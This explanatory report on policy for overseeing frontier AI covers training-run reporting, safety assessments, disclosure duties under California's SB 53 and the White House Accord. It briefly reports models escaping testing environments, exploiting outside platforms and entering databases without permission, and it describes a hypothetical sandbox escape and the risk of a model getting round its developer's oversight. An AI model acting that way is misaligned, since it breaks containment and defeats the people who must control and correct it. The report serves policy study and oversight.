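# Policy tools for overseeing frontier AI: training-run reporting, safety assessments and transparency

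## What the three policy tools are

Governments and companies try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models partly through rules on the companies that build them. They worry that someone will use a model to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and that a model will act in ways its makers neither intend nor can stop. Three policy tools recur in laws and promises since 2023. A developer (the company that trains a model) may have to report a large training run to a government. It may also have to assess whether its model is contained, aligned and possible to shut down, and to tell the authorities or the public what it found and what it did about it. The European Union and California have made parts of this compulsory. The US federal government required training-run reports in October 2023, dropped the requirement in January 2025, and turned to a voluntary accord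 with six companies in September 2026.

### Frontier models, training runs and training compute

An AI model of this kind is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. The developer sets these numbers through a training run, a computation that starts from arbitrary values and uses an enormous body of text and other data to adjust them little by little until the outputs improve. A training run can occupy thousands of specialised chips for months, and further rounds usually follow to train the model to follow instructions or use software. The result is a file that anyone who obtains it can run with enough chips, so a model can do harm before its developer has released it.

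Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) defined frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This standard changes whenever someone releases a better model, and a company planning a training run cannot be sure whether the resulting model will meet it. Lawmakers have mostly preferred a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained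 with more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original run and any later fine-tuning. Thirty thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second without pause, would take about 39 days to reach that threshold.

Governments have chosen different thresholds. The European Union's is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. SB 53 also limits its heavier duties to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that under Executive Order 14409, a federal order of June 2026, officials are instead to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" by using classified tests of its ability to carry out cyber operations.

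### Changing the model and placing duties on its builder

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) defines a mitigation as "an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk". Technical mitigations change the model or the systems around it. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) lists those that the forum's members, who are AI developers, use or study. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse harmful requests. They can run a second program that checks inputs and outputs and intervenes when it detects a problem. They can also confine the model to a sandbox, a computing environment with limited access to anything outside it.

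Training-run reports, safety assessments and disclosure rules are non-technical mitigations. They govern how people and organisations act, including who must test a model, who may approve its release and whom the company must tell when something goes wrong. None of them makes a model safer by itself. A rule that a developer must test its sandbox and report escapes doesn't make the sandbox more secure until an engineer repairs it. But outsiders have no reason to trust even a sound sandbox if they can't inspect it.

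Lawmakers can't easily pick the best technical measure and require it, because the engineering is unsettled. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a model can piece together dangerous knowledge from harmless training data, and that it remains an open question whether alignment training works reliably. Official documents therefore tend to focus on process. When the MIT AI Risk Initiative extracted 831 mitigations from 13 frameworks, testing and auditing came up most often (127 times), followed by risk management (125), while measures to align the model itself were rare. These counts show how often the frameworks mention each kind of measure, which may differ from how much it matters.

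### The problem each tool addresses

Training-run reports tell a government what companies are training, which it may not otherwise know. The UK government described a "large information asymmetry" between developers and those who oversee them, and sketched what a report could contain. Before the run, the developer would tell the authority the maximum compute it plans to use, where the chips are and who supplies them. It would also provide evidence from smaller models that the full run is acceptably safe, and name the dangerous capabilities it expects to see. It would send updates during the run. Governments can also look for runs through the companies that rent out computing power. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required training-run reports, also directed the Commerce Department to set out how foreign resellers of American cloud computing must verify their foreign customers'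 identities (Federal Register, 2023).

Safety assessments address what the developer itself may not know. A company can train a model without having checked its containment, its alignment or whether it can be shut down. Containment means keeping the model and its actions inside the systems it has permission to use. Alignment is the degree to which the model pursues what its developers and users intend. Shutdown means promptly and reliably stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control, which excludes stolen copies. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. An assessment is part of a risk management process, the repeated cycle of identifying, analysing, judging and treating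 risks, with someone named as responsible. Developers commonly test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they add safeguards, test those, and then decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue.

Even if the developer has done all this, outsiders cannot judge its claim that the model is safe. Transparency rules address that problem. The UK government compared them to the leaflet in a box of medicine. The main documents are the safety framework, the transparency report and the incident report. The safety framework sets out which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The transparency report, often called a "system card", comes out with a model. The incident report notifies an authority that a model has caused or nearly caused serious harm. The rules do not aim for full openness, because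 a public account of exactly how testers got weapons advice out of a model would help people who want to misuse it. Developers may therefore give regulators details that they keep from the public.

The three tools overlap. A training-run report is itself an early disclosure to a government, and much of a transparency report consists of assessment results.

### One model from plan to use

A company with two billion dollars in yearly revenue that plans a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would meet both of SB 53's thresholds, for compute and for revenue.

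The UK government's list would have the company describe and justify a training run to the authorities at the planning stage. The company would also assess the risks before training begins, because a dangerous model can leak or be stolen even if the company never intends to sell it. SB 53 doesn't require the company to announce a run, but it does require a published safety framework from the start of training at the latest.

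During training, the company can stop at checkpoints to test the partly trained model and compare its capabilities with the company's predictions. Under the British list, the company shares the results with the government and is prepared to pause if the model crosses a threshold before the agreed safeguards are in place. SB 53 contains almost nothing about this stage, though the framework must cover the security of unreleased weights.

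The next stage is internal deployment, when the company uses the model in its own work. Staff may have it write software or do research, perhaps with access to the company's own systems, and containment and shutdown then become practical concerns. Under AGORA's text of SB 53, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model extensively inside the firm. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The public learns nothing at this stage, because the summaries are confidential and the duty to publish begins only when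 the company "deploys" the model, which the act defines as making it available to someone else.

The company must publish its transparency report on or before the day of release. The report gives the model's intended uses and restrictions, summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states how far third-party assessors (outside bodies that test models or check a developer's claims) took part.

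Once customers are using the model, the company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the company substantially modifies the model, it must produce a new transparency report. The British list also includes retesting the model at regular intervals, and the results may lead the company to restrict access or withdraw the model.

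### Four degrees of compulsion

Any of the tools can be optional or obligatory, and most of the political argument concerns how obligatory each should be.

A voluntary promise is a developer's commitment that no law was written specifically to enforce. In July 2023, seven American companies made such promises to the White House, including testing before release, partly by independent experts. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces them. The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it is one page long, provides for outside evaluators and board oversight, and is "morally binding" in President Trump's words. The signatories have since agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's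 AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Mandatory disclosure requires a developer to reveal what it does about safety but lets the developer decide what to do. SB 53, the main American example, goes a little further by requiring a large developer to write its own safety framework and comply with it. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into ones the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

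Under a mandatory standard, the authority decides what counts as safe enough, or at least which steps a developer must take, and penalises developers that fall short. California's recommendations of November 2026 would move the state in this direction. In them, the Governor proposes that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline standards, with independent testing at every stage from training onwards.

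Prior approval goes furthest. The developer may not train, use or release a model until an authority permits it, much as a drug company may not sell a new medicine until the regulator has cleared it. Two similar powers are easy to confuse with prior approval. California's recommendations include authority to order a shutdown in an emergency, but that power would apply to a model that already exists. Executive Order 14409 provides for the government to see certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners do, but the framework published in the Federal Register is voluntary.

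No landmark in the table below made official permission a general condition for releasing a frontier model.

| Date | Landmark | Degree of compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven US companies make safety commitments to the White House | Voluntary promise |
| October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires reports on large training runs | Mandatory disclosure, to government |
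| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force | Mandatory disclosure and mandatory standard |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill on safety protocols and shutdown | Mandatory standard, never in force |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | The reporting duty ends |
| July 2025 | The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI appears | Voluntary way of meeting the Act's duties |
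| September 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | Mandatory disclosure |
| August 2026 | EU powers to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models begin | Penalties back the existing duties |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary promise |
| November 2026 | California publishes recommendations for state safety standards | Mandatory standard, proposed |

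### Three views

Basu reported the reactions to the Accord of President Trump and his adviser David Sacks, who hold that the companies are accepting responsibility for safety and can police themselves, without rules that might stifle the technology. Supporters of mandatory disclosure hold that developers know most about their own models and should design their own safeguards, as long as the law makes them show their evidence and lets public bodies check it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) sets out this case. Others want government standards, approval before release or limits on development. Like the Governor of California, they hold that leaving safety to the companies lets the fox guard the henhouse, and that the state must be able to set the rules and stop a dangerous model.

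## The case for voluntary commitments and existing law

President Trump's administration has made the fullest official case against new duties for AI developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of Executive Order 14409, credits America's lead in AI to its industry's talent and to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also acknowledges that advanced models bring new national security problems. Opponents of new duties believe that a law written now would cause considerable damage without reducing the danger much. They think companies' voluntary commitments and existing law can manage the risks in the meantime.

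### Why new mandates might do harm

One objection to new AI laws is that they can't keep up with the technology. A legislature may need a year or more to pass a statute and as long again to amend it, while developers change how they build and test models every few months. A law that had told companies in 2023 exactly how to test a chatbot would be of little use for testing models that work for hours with access to other software. Companies would still have to run the old tests, using staff who could have been designing better ones. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, agrees in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that the technology "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track", but he concludes that mandatory transparency is the right place to start. The objection is strong against a law that prescribes a test, but much weaker against one that lets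 the company choose the test and requires it to publish the result.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, wrote on X that "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and that start-ups were suffering for it. Regulatory capture is when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that Sacks used the term again for a plan by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that includes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing. Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size, because someone has to write the documents, run the tests and answer the regulator's letters. A large company can spread that cost over billions in sales, which a start-up doesn't have. It may therefore welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs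 its rivals more.

A much-cited estimate of the compliance burden comes from Europe and concerns a different kind of rule. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, calculated that a small or medium-sized business using a "high-risk" AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, could pay up to €400,000 to comply and lose 40% of its profits. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, whose cost figures he had used, replied that he had overstated the burden. The burden is different for frontier models, because lawmakers have mostly exempted small companies. If the heavier duties in California's SB 53 cost five million dollars a year to meet (a figure chosen only for illustration), a company at the act's $500 million revenue threshold would spend 1% of its revenue. The concern about smaller companies is therefore a better argument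 about where later laws might set their thresholds than an objection to SB 53.

A company that operates nationwide also has to follow every state's law at once. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks, shows where state laws differ. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California sets deadlines that vary with severity. Illinois requires an outside evaluation of the developer's models, but California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used one. A company can still comply with all these laws by meeting the shortest deadline and hiring the evaluator, though this adds work. CSIS also found that all nine frameworks call for a written safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of risk and measures to reduce it. The differences could still grow, as states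 have introduced hundreds of AI bills of all kinds.

Another argument against new rules is competition with China. CGTN (2026) quoted Sacks as calling unnecessary regulation "the biggest threat to innovation in America" and saying that winning the AI race meant clearing away hurdles put up by state legislatures. If American developers slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world may end up with equally dangerous models built by companies that American law can't control. The strength of this argument depends on how long a rule delays a model. SB 53 contains no waiting period, but a system of prior approval could delay a model by weeks or months, so competition with China is mainly an argument against prior approval.

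### Federal pre-emption

Pre-emption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. The administration then turned to its existing powers. According to CSIS, its AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding to states whose AI rules might make the money less effective. The plan also proposed that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state rules obstruct its work. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override current and future state laws.

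Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026 to gather comments before introducing a bill. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have to address catastrophic risks and disclose them. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026), Obernolte says the country needs one clear framework that protects people from emerging risks and keeps the United States in the lead.

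The plan had little support beyond its sponsors. House Democrats rejected it within hours, Tech Times reported, and labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The draft shows that pre-emption and voluntary commitments are separate causes, although the same people often support both. If Congress overrides state laws and imposes its own disclosure duties, disclosure becomes compulsory nationwide. If it overrides them without imposing any, SB 53 probably lapses and only voluntary commitments remain. Stopping the states early would also limit what Congress can learn from them. CSIS regards the states as test beds, where the most demanding proposals, such as the vetoed SB 1047, failed and modest ones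 that copied what companies already did became law. People drafting a federal bill are now borrowing from those modest laws, and would have had less to borrow if Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025.

### Three rounds of promises

The voluntary route began in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. The companies promised to test models before release, share information about risks with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, and let outsiders report weaknesses. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, publish reports on what their models can and cannot do, study AI's effects on society, and apply AI to large social problems. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The signatories meant the commitments to last until regulation covered much the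 same ground, so they fit poorly as a precedent for relying on voluntary commitments instead of regulation.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies went further and agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting thresholds at which the risk from a model becomes intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. Twenty companies eventually signed. This second promise was demanding, but the terms were loose because each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them. CSIS counts the Seoul text among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared. CSIS suggests that companies favour such texts because they want freedom to decide according to their own products and business, which need not mean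 that they want to do less.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026, signed by President Trump and the heads of six companies. Singh (2026), in *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*, lists its four layers of control. Each company is to have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, so that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
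- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu.

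At first none of this had a date. The administration's AI task force, which according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, adopted its charter in October, met the companies on 3 December and agreed a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the dates:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
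| 31 December 2026 | Set up its safety team, engage an auditor from outside, and announce how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring those controls up to a minimum standard of its own, and try to convene the board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord |

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023. Anyone can ask in January whether Meta has hired an auditor, though it is harder to tell whether the hiring has made anything safer. The companies write their own minimum standards, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Neither the four layers nor the December timetable commits the companies to publishing the auditors' findings. Amazon and Microsoft, which took part in 2023, are not among the six signatories.

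### How far companies kept the earlier promises

The case for compulsion would be much weaker if companies reliably kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed rubric based on the eight 2023 commitments to score all 16 signatories on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

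Part of the Seoul promise is easy to check because it had a clear deadline and a clear deliverable. Twelve companies had published safety frameworks when Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) assessed them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting every best practice found among the twelve would score 52%.

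Defenders of the voluntary route can fairly object to both sets of numbers. Wang and colleagues could score only public evidence, so a company with excellent security that chose not to describe it would get zero. Stelling and colleagues used a standard that no company had agreed to meet, so a low mark doesn't show a broken promise. Most of the signatories also published a framework with no law to make them, and legislators later built statutes around such documents. But the first objection also points to a weakness in voluntary commitments. If outsiders can't tell a company that quietly keeps its promise from one that ignores it, they have little reason to trust the promise, and the company has little to lose by breaking it. A duty to disclose would address that problem without telling companies how to secure their models.

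### Government review before release

Voluntary government testing has spread quickly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous capabilities before release under agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The administration can cite this testing as an example of developers cooperating without a law requiring it.

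Executive Order 14409 added a second channel in June, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reported to find thousands of software vulnerabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the voluntary framework covers, and a developer may ask for a decision while its model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer may work with officials to choose which trusted partners get access after the government does. Under the order, none of this authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models.

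But ten days after Trump signed the order, the government barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. Two weeks later, officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI held back its new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. It planned to start with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

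OpenAI complied, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. Sacks blamed Anthropic. In O'Brien's account, he said Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. On that reading, June was an emergency and should not be used to judge the voluntary system. But a company that has just seen a competitor lose its newest models to a government directive isn't in a strong position to refuse a request. For a few weeks, the United States had something close to prior approval for two companies, with no statute setting out what tests a model had to pass or how long officials could take.

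The finished framework has not publicly settled those questions. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials completed it by the 1 August deadline but declined to disclose its contents or who had seen it. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the participating companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The White House had still not published the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

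Because of this secrecy, Sacks's own argument also counts against the administration. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that large companies had read the rules for reviewing models while most developers of open-source models had not. A start-up can at least read SB 53, but it can't prepare for a test it has only heard about in the news. Voluntary arrangements can favour large firms as much as statutes do when the government negotiates them with those firms in private.

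### What existing law already reaches

Supporters of this view also argue that most of the conduct people fear is already illegal. The White House's order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, under statutes on computer crime, identity fraud and wire fraud. Those statutes work well enough against a criminal who uses a model to attack a bank, but they are poorly suited to cases where a model leaves its test environment and enters someone else's system without being told to. The main computer crime statute generally requires that a person acted knowingly or intentionally, and careless containment doesn't meet that requirement.

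Consumer protection law applies more directly to the developer's own conduct. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that advertises a safety commitment and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers. Voluntary promises can therefore have legal force, which their critics tend to overlook. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this approach in 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation begun that summer. According to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026), the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reported that Anthropic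 expected the inquiry might bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

So existing law can make a frontier developer hand over internal safety records, and perhaps even redesign a product, which strengthens the case for relying on it alongside voluntary commitments. But the FTC was asking about incidents that had already happened. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and has to win an order and then show that the company broke it. Its powers also centre on harm to consumers, so they apply less directly to a model that a company uses only internally and has not sold or advertised.

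Liability law better addresses the complaint about timing, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, without a regulator telling it how. This works when a court can trace the damage to the company and the company can afford to pay for it, but a catastrophe might meet neither condition. If someone caused $100 billion of damage with a model's help and the developer was worth $20 billion, the developer could lose at most $20 billion and would have no financial reason to consider the other $80 billion. The victims would also have to prove that the developer had been careless, using test results and internal warnings that they might not know existed.

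In 2026, the government did once act under existing law before harm occurred, using its export powers to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models. The directive was quick but crude. It targeted users by nationality but also cut off Americans, and it set no requirements for Anthropic's containment, testing or ability to shut a model down.

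## The case for mandatory disclosure

Supporters of mandatory disclosure and opponents of new duties on AI companies agree that nobody yet knows enough to write good technical rules. But supporters argue that if the companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do, the law should make them share it, because legislators will need that evidence to decide what else to require, if anything.

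### From a veto to "trust but verify"

The idea took its present form in California after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. That bill would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the later bill, quotes Newsom's reasons. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

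Newsom had Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace lead a working group on what to do instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out the group's conclusions that June. The group took no position on any bill, but proposed that the state rely on developers' knowledge of their technology while making sure others can check what developers say about it, an approach it called "trust but verify".

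Their argument builds on what an international group of scientists led by Yoshua Bengio had called an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may make rules that turn out to be useless, while one that waits for good evidence may have no time to respond if models' abilities suddenly jump. In 2025 the evidence on the gravest dangers was thin. Experts who looked at the same findings on hacking, biological attacks and loss of control disagreed about whether large-scale harm was months or decades away. The working group described the available tests as "nascent and ad hoc". Without settling this dispute, a legislature can require the companies that run the tests to report what they find, which is useful whichever experts turn out to be right.

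Developers were publishing too little for that purpose. The working group drew on the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they disclosed. The average score was 47% for the risks of their models, 31% for the steps they took against those risks and 15% for the effects of the models in use. The group also looked at older industries. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research on their products, and energy companies learned more about climate change from their own studies than they told policymakers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a government that depends on a company's own account of its research can miss its chance to act, though they don't suggest that AI companies have the same motives.

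A law would be unnecessary if companies volunteered this information, but *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains why even a cooperative company may hold back. A developer that reports a near miss may damage its reputation, expose itself to lawsuits or reveal something useful to competitors, and it can't be sure they will be equally frank. A legal duty applies to all developers, so each has less to lose by being honest. California's legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks normal practice, but that some of them reported too little or inconsistently.

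Some people who are usually wary of regulation also support this view. John Bailey of AEI values mandatory transparency as a way to hold developers to their safety commitments. In November 2026, researchers from the Carnegie Endowment, GovAI and other institutions restated the case in *Trust but Verify*. By then, models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and had got into outside databases without permission. The researchers think the evidence dilemma remains. They value SB 53 mainly because it will produce evidence for later laws, and they write that it "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

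Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the outcome. Cuéllar, who co-led the 2025 working group and helped write the 2026 report, now works at Anthropic. One of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, and one of its writers has joined the California office that receives developers' reports. These moves don't make their argument wrong, but developers can easily accept a policy that lets them design their own safeguards.

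The argument for mandatory disclosure is strongest if danger grows gradually and shows up in tests before it does any harm, because each round of reports then gives the legislature better grounds for the next law. The argument is weaker if danger jumps suddenly, which is the possibility that makes waiting dangerous, because legislators need months to act on a report and SB 53 gives officials no power to hold a model back in the meantime.

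### Who should receive what

Some safety information would also help people who want to misuse a model, so any duty to disclose has to specify who sees what. Kolt and colleagues, three of whom did the work at Google DeepMind, propose that companies report details of how they build and use their models, including upcoming training runs, only to government, because competitors could profit from those details. Companies would share test results, incidents, near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of their safeguards with government, other developers and independent experts.

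Each recipient would use the information differently. Only government can make rules or call in national security specialists, so it needs the most information. Other developers may be building models with the same weakness and can correct it before release. Experts in a field such as virology can judge whether a test was sound, while officials may not know enough to do so. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, so that no company could learn from others' mistakes while hiding its own.

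Kolt and colleagues work out who should receive which information for cybersecurity and biology. For example, the company would tell only the government where the data centres for its training runs are, but would share the results of attempts to break into its systems with all recipients. They admit they can't draw the line precisely. A new alignment method may be both a safeguard that every developer ought to know about and an advance that the company would like to keep to itself.

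Their scheme gives the general public no direct role. Bommasani and colleagues put much more weight on public scrutiny, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice that a technology is doing harm, and governments have few people looking for it. They accept that some information should stay confidential. A company should warn those who can fix a specific vulnerability before it tells everyone else, and it can give sensitive commercial information to the government alone, provided the government can keep it safe. But they think companies could publish far more without much extra work or competitive harm, since much of the information already exists in internal documents and competitors know some of it anyway.

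Suppose a model escapes its sandbox during a test by exploiting a flaw in widely used software. Under these principles, the government would receive the full report, including how the company trained the model. Other developers and outside experts would learn how the escape worked and what stopped it, but not the training details. The public would learn that a model had escaped, how serious it was and what the company had done about it. The description of the flaw would be withheld until the software's makers had fixed it.

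However, a company that must report every test result may run fewer tests if people who sue it can use those results against it. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that the law protect companies from liability arising from their reports. They also suggest removing the developer's name from some reports before competitors see them, although officials would still know it. Governments would need to be able to understand the reports and protect them from theft, an ability that Kolt and colleagues say they will have to build over time.

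### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law adopts key elements of the working group's report, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

The act's compute threshold determines which companies are "frontier developers", and its revenue threshold determines which of those are "large". Under AGORA's text of the act, a company that has started a training run meets the compute threshold if it intends the run to reach 10^26 operations, even if it hasn't yet. The revenue threshold is $500 million, including the revenue of any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner, so a small laboratory belonging to a technology giant counts as large. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had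 proposed the revenue test in July 2025 to spare smaller start-ups, with a threshold of $100 million, which the legislature raised to $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tests for them, what safeguards it applies, how it reviews those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover recognised standards, the security of unreleased weights, the response to serious incidents, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the risk from internal use, including the danger that a model gets round the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

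Shutdown isn't among these topics. The committee's amendments would have required developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control, but not to keep that ability. The final act doesn't include the disclosure requirement.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report. The basic report gives the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions, and the developer's website and contact details. Only large developers must also cover risk assessments and outside assessors, and say what else they did to follow their frameworks. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required disclosure of how long outside assessors had spent with the model, whether they were independent and what limits the developer had placed on what they could say. If releasing the model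 would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would have had to explain why it was going ahead. Under the final wording, a developer could probably cover the outside assessors' involvement in a sentence or two.

The July version would also have required companies to publish their assessments of risk from internal deployment on their websites. Under the final act, large developers send the state only summaries, which are exempt from public records requests and open only to officials with a specific need to see them. The working group generally preferred public scrutiny to this kind of confidentiality. The difference matters because a company's most capable model may be one it uses internally and nobody outside has heard of.

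Companies may redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official has to approve a redaction before publication. If a company redacted an embarrassing test result as a trade secret, it would probably face a challenge only if someone grew suspicious and the Attorney General took up the case.

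The act bans frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. A company would break this rule if it said its model couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon after its own tests had suggested otherwise, but not if it had run a reasonable test, found nothing and turned out to be wrong. The ban gives outsiders some reason to believe the other documents. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents, a term that the act defines narrowly.

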